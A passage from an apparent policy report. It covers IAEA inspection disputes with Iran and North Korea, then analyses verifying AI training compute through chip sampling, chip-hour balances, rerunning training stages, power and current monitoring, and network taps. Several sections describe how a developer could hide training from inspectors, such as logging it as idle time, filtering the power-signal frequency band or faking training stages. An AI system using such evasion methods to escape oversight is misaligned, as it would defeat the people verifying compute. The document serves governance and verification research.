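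A language requirement can shrink the pool of eligible inspectors very quickly, even though it has a legitimate use in ensuring that inspectors can read a plant's logbooks. If the IAEA had 250 inspectors, of whom one in ten spoke the language and one in ten was an expert on enrichment, it could expect only two or three to meet both conditions.

### Iran's refusals of individual inspectors

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Weeks later Iran barred 38 inspectors, reportedly all from Western countries that had supported the sanctions. The IAEA said it still had enough designated inspectors to do its work there.

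In June 2010 Iran barred two IAEA inspectors who had just reported that equipment was missing from a Tehran laboratory. Iran said the report was false and accused them of leaking information. The IAEA stood by both the report and the inspectors. It also complained that Iran was hampering inspections by repeatedly objecting to inspectors who knew its plants. The IAEA's Board of Governors took no formal action.

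Iran's next large refusal, in September 2023, targeted expert inspectors. According to the IAEA (2023), Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors who knew enrichment technology unusually well and had done essential work at its enrichment plants. This and another recent withdrawal removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors for the country. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. The ministry did not accuse the inspectors themselves of anything in that statement.

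Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called Iran's barring of inspectors a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* notes that the Board took no action on it at its November 2023 meeting. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the decision, and that November Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

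The number of inspectors refused is a poor measure of the harm. The IAEA coped with losing 38 inspectors in 2007 because it had others who could do the same work, but it had far fewer who could replace the enrichment experts. Inspections continued in both cases, which made it hard to invoke paragraph 9 against Iran.

Iran had a more specific complaint when it refused two more inspectors in August 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the agency's account:

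1. On 14 May, inspectors at the Fordow enrichment plant used some pages of its design information.
2. They took the pages back to Vienna by mistake, instead of leaving them in the IAEA's working area at the plant.
3. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran that it regretted the oversight.
4. On 14 August, Iran wrote that the two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement, and objected to their designation.

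The IAEA considered the refusal unjustified, because the pages held nothing that compromised the plant's security and nobody had breached confidentiality. However, the pages did describe parts of the plant's interior, and American aircraft had bombed Fordow in June, so Iran's unwillingness to accept an apology was understandable. Paragraph 9 allowed Iran to refuse the inspectors whether or not its reasons were sound.

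### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times between 1989 and 1991. The country might therefore have had much more plutonium than it admitted.

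American satellite images showed two undeclared sites nearby that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have helped the IAEA estimate how much plutonium North Korea had really made. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had no connection to its nuclear programme. The Board looked at the satellite images and gave North Korea a month to comply.

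North Korea instead announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but still did not open the two sites.

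North Korea destroyed evidence when it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in 1994. The IAEA wanted to set aside selected rods, because measuring them could have shown how long the fuel had been in use and whether earlier fuel was missing. North Korea refused and mixed up the rods so that nobody could tell where each had been in the reactor.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for two power reactors and fuel oil. The deal kept inspectors at Yongbyon for eight years, but it postponed the questions about North Korea's past plutonium production until the new reactors were well advanced, and the reactors were never finished.

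The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. In December, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another agreement, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out a second test a month later.

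### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

The IAEA found traces of uranium at several places Iran had never declared and spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 its Board ruled that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

When the bombing started, the IAEA stopped its inspections with Iran's agreement. It withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. This first interruption was therefore not a refusal by Iran. But on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. The IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

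In August Iran proposed that the IAEA request inspections of undamaged plants case by case. For damaged plants, Iran would first send a report and then negotiate the next steps. The IAEA would not accept terms that departed from the existing agreement. On 9 September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo that was closer to the normal rules. The IAEA would give advance notice of inspections at undamaged plants, and Iran would report as early as possible on the damaged plants and the material in them.

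The IAEA promptly announced inspections in Tehran and Isfahan. According to the IAEA's next quarterly report, from November 2025, Iran at first admitted inspectors to only one research reactor in Tehran. After a reminder in October, it opened three more plants there. It never sent the report on the damaged plants. When the Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding full compliance, Iran declared the Cairo understanding void the same day.

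Inspections of undamaged plants nevertheless continued until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By then, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged plants at least once. The thirteenth was a power station in early construction and had no nuclear material.

| Period | Where the IAEA inspected |
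|---|---|
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | Nowhere |
| 27 August to 12 November 2025 | The three units at the Bushehr nuclear power station and four plants in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Five more undamaged plants, four in Isfahan and one in Karaj, and a smaller location in Tehran |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | Nowhere |
| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| 4 June to 11 September 2026 | Nowhere |
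| 12 to 15 September 2026 | Bushehr |

The Associated Press, which saw a confidential IAEA report in November, gives the September dates in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The article describes Bushehr as the only plant inspected since June 2025, but the IAEA's reports show this is true only since February 2026.

Iran has not let inspectors into any bombed plant since the first strikes. Bushehr, the only site now open to them, is one of the less worrying places in Iran's programme because its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to only about 4.5%.

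### The uranium nobody has checked

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this before the strikes, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' past operation. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60%.

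At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is 10.6 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, which is why news reports often say that Iran could make ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. By mid-November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to check any of the stock for 17 months, although it aims to detect diversion of such material within one month.

Satellite images have been of limited help. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The IAEA could not tell what the vehicles were carrying, so it asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran answered that they had come under illegal attack. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the uranium remains at one site, but nobody outside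 Iran can confirm this.

There is also an enrichment plant in Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025 and agreed to a visit, which the IAEA had to cancel when the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Iran may have declared it late because in February 2021 it stopped applying a rule that requires states to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a facility. The IAEA says no state can drop the rule by itself.

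The IAEA warned Iran in January 2026 that it would not be able to rule out diversion without reports and access. Its safeguards report for 2025 drew no conclusion about whether Iran's uranium was still in peaceful use because the IAEA had no basis for one, not because it was accusing Iran of diversion.

### Iran's reasons and the IAEA's reply

Iran argues mainly that normal inspection is impossible for a country under attack. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the strikes and continuing threats had made ordinary safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In September its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that Iran could not give inspectors safe access to the bombed plants. Later that month, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*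 (2026).

Iran has also raised concerns about confidentiality. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the IAEA that nobody should disclose or misuse what inspectors learned. This concern is hard to dismiss, because a report stating exactly where the uranium is would help anyone planning another strike. The IAEA's confidentiality rules were meant mainly to protect industrial secrets, and Iran would have to rely on them to protect information that could get people killed.

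The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. But it told Iran in February 2026 that cooperation could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. It also said Iran had not responded to its offer to discuss how inspectors might get access to the bombed plants. In November it suggested that Iran consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back, and said it could resume work at short notice.

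Danger alone doesn't explain which plants Iran has opened to inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site on four dates in March and April 2026. One attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran admitted inspectors there five weeks after the last report. In a joint statement that June, which the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that Iran allowed visits when they suited its interests.

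The safeguards agreement contains no exception for war, and the risk of revealing a target is not a good reason for Iran to send no report for over a year. Iran could answer that inspecting Bushehr reveals no new target, because everyone knows where its fuel is, while inspecting the hidden uranium might. That may be a good reason to negotiate special arrangements for the hidden uranium, such as checking it at an agreed place away from its usual store.

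### What the Board and the Security Council can do

When a state blocks verification, the IAEA's Board can demand urgent action under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, even if the state has asked for arbitration. It can also find under paragraph 19 that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion. The Board can make that finding without proving that the state has taken any material, so a state cannot avoid it by hiding the evidence.

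Besides reporting the state to the Security Council after such a finding, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance, ask for the return of equipment and material the agency supplied, or suspend the state's rights as a member. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. These penalties can hurt a country that depends on the IAEA for training or equipment, but they would matter much less to one that wanted nuclear weapons and could build its own plants.

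The Board used both paragraphs against Iran, but it took its time:

| Date | For / against / abstaining | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 / 3 / 11 | Iran is in non-compliance, and the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 / 3 / 12 | Iran must cooperate fully, and the Director General must report on it before each quarterly meeting |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 / 3 / 10 | Iran must declare its nuclear stocks and give inspectors access without delay |
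| 9 September 2026 | 23 / 3 / 8 | The Director General must report the non-compliance to the Security Council |

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on the day it found non-compliance, but it waited almost 15 months to report Iran. In a speech introducing the September resolution, also published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors said that the Statute made reporting mandatory, but that the Board had repeatedly put it off to give Iran time to change course. The delay left room for diplomacy, and an interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026 seemed to offer a way to restore access. Grossi said that the agreement required access for inspectors, but Tehran indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access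 to Iran*.

Iran rejected the September resolution as unlawful. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the supposed violations on the American and Israeli attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). This is a reasonable explanation for some of the missed inspections, but not for the original finding of non-compliance, which concerned undeclared sites and was made by the Board the day before the first attack.

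The referral imposed no penalty. The Security Council discussed Iran on 27 October, and Grossi again asked for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Both had voted against the resolution in the Board, where they have no veto.

The Council was more united after the Board first reported Iran to it in 2006. It ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions. Under a 2015 deal with major powers, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief, and in January 2016 it began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally. Pressure and negotiation together won the IAEA wider access, but this took nearly ten years. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February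 2021.

The old UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Their return restored the Council's orders that Iran stop enrichment and admit inspectors. Iran regards the return as void and is ignoring these orders, which a new resolution would largely repeat.

### An alarm without a lock

Inspections revealed problems in both countries. In North Korea, laboratory analysis showed the plutonium declaration to be false within months of the first inspections, before the Additional Protocol existed. In Iran, inspectors found uranium traces that the government couldn't satisfactorily explain, and documented the growth of its highly enriched uranium stock. Inspections also gave governments that otherwise disagreed a shared set of figures to argue from.

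The IAEA could not force either state to grant access. Access depended on what the state expected to gain from allowing it, and on whether powerful governments agreed on how to respond to a refusal. North Korea let inspectors stay for eight years while it had a deal worth keeping, and expelled them when the deal failed. The Security Council's sanctions after 2006 did not persuade it to give up its weapons.

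Force did not restore verification in Iran either. The strikes damaged the enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. Other governments may conclude that accurate declarations help their enemies choose targets. They may equally conclude that stockpiling 60% uranium is dangerous, with or without inspectors. Which conclusion they reach could affect their willingness to accept inspections for years.

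Even if Iran readmits the IAEA, inspectors won't be able to account for the 440.9 kg just by checking it against a list and weighing it. Some may lie under rubble, and some may have leaked from damaged containers or been moved to another site. If inspectors recovered 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain almost one significant quantity, and they would have to decide how much of it the bombing could have destroyed and how much someone might have taken.

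## Could training compute be accounted for like nuclear material?

An inspector who doubts a figure in a uranium plant's books can usually weigh the drum of material again. In a data centre, inspectors can recount the chips, as they would fuel assemblies, but not the operations the chips performed. They have to infer those from logs, power use or network traffic, or by repeating part of the work. Accounts of operations therefore have the measurement problems of a nuclear plant that handles material in bulk, but inspectors cannot correct these accounts by taking a physical inventory.

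### IAEA tools and their AI counterparts

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She considered how complex the counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing and able to build it, and how soon. She discusses three of the tools in detail:

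| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents, chip shipments and similar material | High | Researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more than the law requires, such as summaries of their compute use | Medium | Some developers already publish safety information, but it depends on their goodwill |
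| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand it |

The tool with the lowest rating matters most for compute accounting. The IAEA uses its open-source database to check states' declarations. A similar database for AI might reveal a data centre that a company had not disclosed, but it would provide little information about how long the chips ran or what they were used for. The accounts would have to start from an inventory.

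Krawec's rating is low more because an institution is missing than because of a technical obstacle. Data-centre operators must track their hardware to repair and replace it, so much of the list probably exists already. She also recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks such as inspections, much as the IAEA does.

### Counting the chips

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at a data centre, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,000 of them are missing. The IAEA's sampling formula gives:

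n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) = 299.1

The inspectors therefore need to check about 300 chips at random. The number depends almost entirely on the share of chips that is missing, not on the size of the data centre:

| Declared chips | Missing chips | Random checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2,952 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
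| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,992 |

Inspectors would need to test chips as well as read their serial numbers, because an operator could put the right label on a broken chip or an older model. They could give each selected chip a short calculation and time it, much as inspectors use a quick radiation reading to check whether a can holds any plutonium at all. Some chips can also sign a message with a secret key, which would identify the individual chip. The inspectors would have to make sure the answers came from the rack in front of them and not over the network from another building.

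Seals and cameras could show whether the operator had moved chips during the count, as they do for plutonium in a store. Large data centres replace failed chips all the time, which would complicate the accounts, but the operator could report each replacement as an inventory change.

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, 1,000 missing chips would need about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who checked 300 chips every three months would probably notice the loss long before then. With 10,000 missing chips, a training run of that size would take 29 days, so quarterly visits would be too late.

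### Counting the operations

Now suppose all 100,000 chips are present and have spent 90 days training one model. At 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilisation is again the weak point. If it was really 45%, the chips performed another 3.9 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU threshold. To rule out a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to know the average utilisation over the 90 days to within about 1.3 percentage points.

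There is a second way to estimate the total, starting from the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The hardware estimate is higher by 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the closest equivalent here to material unaccounted for. An honest developer could explain the gap by saying that utilisation was 38.6%, not 40%, but a developer that had trained a second model above the EU threshold could give the same explanation.

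The rule of thumb is also less useful when much of training is reinforcement learning, because the model then generates a lot of text, and generating a token takes fewer operations than learning from one. The developer would have to declare generation and learning separately, and inspectors would have to check both.

More frequent readings would reduce random errors but not a constant error, such as a power meter always reading 2% too low. The same is true of stocktakes at a nuclear plant.

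### A compute balance

It is easier to account for the chips' time than for their operations. A simple balance would be:

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − training − serving customers − other declared work − idle time

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. It declares 140 million for training, 45 million for serving customers, 15 million for experiments and 12 million for idle or broken chips. That leaves 4 million chip-hours, or 1.9%, unaccounted for. If the company used those hours for secret training at 40% utilisation, it could perform 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the EU threshold.

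Unlike a balance of nuclear material, a balance of chip-hours has no opening or closing stock. An unused chip-hour does not carry over to the next month, and nobody can recount it later, so the balance's accuracy depends on the records made at the time. Any category of use could also conceal training. A company could record secret training as idle time, or run it in the spare capacity of chips that are serving customers, and the hours would still add up.

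Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have worked out such a balance in detail. They want to verify that a company has slowed its AI research by moving compute to other work. Their method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job with its owner, type of chip, time, model and data, and converts the hours to those of a standard chip.
2. It sorts the jobs by whether they could make its AI more capable, and estimates how much compute was idle.
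3. It publishes the shares, for example every two weeks, with the likely error and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle. The rest goes to misuse filters, other research, and customer use that feeds back into training.

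Dean and Larsen think the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. This would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had moved half its compute out of research, but it is too coarse for a training threshold. In the example above, 6% of the chip-hours would allow 1.9 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, nearly twice the EU threshold.

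Companies have started to publish such figures. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how it allocated its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also planned to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Checking what a declared data centre did

The most detailed plan for checking the records is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They adapted a framework that the IAEA uses and drew on interviews with 18 experts. They chose to account for compute because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to find. An inspectorate would have to establish four things:

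- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The developer has no large undeclared collection of chips.

A cheater would choose whichever of these was easiest to get around, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Someone could also combine several small violations, for example by using spare time in a declared data centre along with some hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit to allow for this.

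For the first task, inspectors can repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds, along with the data and code that turned each copy into the next. Inspectors choose some of the stages between copies at random, rerun them and check whether they get the same result.

Suppose the developer has divided the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP run into 100,000 equal stages and faked 1% of them. This is the same sampling problem as the missing chips, so inspectors need to repeat 300 stages to have a 95% chance of finding a fake. That takes about 9.3 × 10^23 operations, or 27 days on 1,000 chips. If there were only 1,000 longer stages, they would have to repeat 259 of them, over a quarter of the whole run. Shorter stages reduce the computation needed for the check, but the developer has to store many more copies of the model.

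Repeating the stages shows that the declared training was real and how many operations it needed, without relying on a utilisation figure. It cannot show that the chips did nothing else at the same time. A developer might also design code or data to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

They propose three kinds of equipment for checking whether the declared work is the whole story:

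| Equipment | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps a signed log of its work | Inspectors have to trust the chip's design and manufacture, and existing versions are probably hackable |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
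| Analog sensors | Meters record physical signs of activity, such as power use, and inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for them | Inspectors need to predict how much power each kind of work should use |

Using the sensors depends on solving the utilisation problem. Given a model and a set of chips, inspectors would have to work out the best utilisation the developer could have achieved and how much power the chips would draw at that level. If the best achievable utilisation for the run above was 39%, a developer that claimed 38.6% would have had little compute left for a second model. Baker and colleagues also list this kind of prediction as an open research problem.

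Any of these checks would require developers to hand over their most valuable secrets, including the finished model and the code that produced it. The proposed solution is a small computing cluster that both the developer and the inspectors can guard and inspect. It would process the developer's data and output little more than a pass or fail. This is stricter than letting inspectors read a sensitive design on the state's own premises, because they would not see the secret at all.

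Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could support all four tasks without new equipment. How well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

The plan covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Smaller jobs could fall within the sensors' margin of error, though on-chip features and network taps might still detect them.

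### Equipment under development

Much of this equipment does not exist in a form that inspectors could use against a dishonest operator. In April 2026 Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rated 20 hardware-level methods of monitoring and control for readiness. These four bear most directly on compute accounting:

| Method | Readiness | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | They leave out a developer's own data centres, and no one combines records from different cloud companies |
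| Software that recognises training from usage data | Usable now if the operator cooperates | It reached 95% accuracy, but without systematic tests against operators trying to evade it |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | It cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation |
| Operation counters that resist tampering | Needs research | They would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread |

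Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that record its operations. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's control software. They would therefore be weak evidence, like readings from a scale that the plant manager could adjust. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

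Researchers have since worked on catching operators who try to hide training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses regular swings in power draw to detect it. Chips that train a model together repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step, about 0.9 times a second in one of the paper's examples. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern. An operator could filter out the narrow band of frequencies that contains the pattern and leave the rest of the power signal unchanged. Even a clear pattern would show only that training was happening, not how many operations it took.

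*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measuring individual chips. It cites a classifier that could use the electric current a chip draws to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy. If it were equally accurate for both, one reading from each of 100,000 correctly declared chips would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Inspectors would need repeated readings before accusing anyone.

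The paper also describes an alternative in which inspectors first record the current that permitted work draws on the operator's own hardware, then look for departures from it. This seems more promising against a clever operator, because inspectors don't need to have seen the trick before. The tests include training that runs alongside declared customer work and uses its spare capacity, a kind of cheating that a balance of chip-hours would miss.

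Inspectors could add network taps to existing data centres, an advantage nacicankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and keep a fingerprint of all the traffic. This would make it harder to send out a model trained secretly inside, though it would not directly prevent the training.

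The tap would have to cover every link. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection, which is typical at the edge of a data centre, could carry that in under three minutes.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines several of these parts. The operator keeps the full record of its work and gives inspectors fingerprints that commit it to that record. Inspectors can later demand a random section of the record, which the operator enters into a secure environment for checking. The operator could not rewrite the record after learning which section the inspectors wanted, because the fingerprints would no longer match. This is close to an IAEA seal on a filing cabinet, and it would let inspectors return to a question months after the operations ended.

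AI verification is still a small field. *AViD Workshop 2026*, held in May on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, brought together just over 100 researchers and engineers. In *AI Verification is needed*, Amodo, a company developing verification technology, compares the task with the work that scientists, engineers and diplomats did on nuclear verification. It wants a red team, a group that tries to defeat the equipment, to control the tests and publish the failures as well as the successes. Those results would be more useful than another accuracy figure from a cooperative laboratory.

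*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. If countries agreed to stop training today, David thinks they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. A compute threshold is harder to verify than a shutdown because inspectors have to establish what the running chips are doing.

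### What would be a significant quantity of compute?

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is now, apart from some improvement in bomb design, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls quickly as developers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

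Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller losses. The table uses the same 100,000-chip data centre and assumes that chips get no faster. It shows how many missing chips could do the same training in 290 days, how many random checks inspectors would need to detect their absence with 95% confidence, and how large an error in utilisation could hide the training inside the declared 90-day run.

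| Years from now | FLOP needed | Missing chips | Random checks | Utilisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 30 | 12.9 points |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,667 | 180 | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 278 | 1,072 | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 | 6,305 | 0.06 points |

Counting chips remains practical for a few years, but estimating operations from utilisation does not, because no plausible log or meter would measure average utilisation to within 0.06 percentage points. The sixfold annual rate may not last or apply equally to every kind of ability, but a threefold rate would only delay the same problems a little.

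Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the thresholds are already out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

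The disclosure complicates the case for compute accounting. Outsiders without access to Anthropic's records got the totals wrong, which strengthens the case for inspection. But even a perfectly accurate inspector would have found most of these models below the Californian threshold and had nothing to report. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that the disclosure covered most of the models but not all, so the strongest may well have used more compute.

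Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

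Others have argued for raising the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10^26 because the compute used for the largest models had been doubling about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI also concluded that regulators would need either to raise a fixed threshold over time or to cope with a large number of models.

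The two sides want to use the threshold for different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as methods improve. A significant quantity of plutonium is a threshold of the second kind, and an inspectorate that copied it would soon have far more developers and much smaller clusters to check. Baker and colleagues would use verification to watch the newest abilities, so that there is time to prepare defences before those abilities spread. They do not think rules can indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or ability.

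Training compute works best as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to decide which developers should notify a regulator and which models deserve closer evaluation, and updating the threshold as technology changes. An error of a few percentage points in utilisation matters less if crossing the threshold leads to a test of the model rather than a penalty. The regulator could also set the notification threshold well below the level that worries it, to allow for measurement error.

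Limits could also apply to something that still exists after training ends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. An inspector with access to that version of the model could measure the loss again, much as a nuclear inspector can weigh a drum of material. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so it would miss any ability the model gained there. The inspector would also have to verify that the developer had handed over the right model.

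## Which government body could keep the accounts for AI compute?

No government body keeps accounts of AI compute the way a nuclear state authority keeps accounts of uranium. The closest is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The office can require a developer to report its compute, and the Commission can fine the developer for a false figure, but the office has no list of the developer's chips to check the figure against.

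| What a nuclear state authority has | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate over operators | Yes | Yes |
| Register of what they hold | Data centres and their energy use, but not chips | None |
| Measurement rules | Guidelines on estimating training compute | A definition of which training counts |
| Regular reports | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold, and the compute figure on request | Safety incidents and risk assessments, but no compute figure |
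| Inspection | Documents and models | No routine inspection |
| Independence from operators | Partial, because the AI Office also promotes European AI | An emergency agency receives the reports and has no role in promoting AI |

### The EU's AI Office

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer must also keep a record of the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed, and give it to the AI Office on request.

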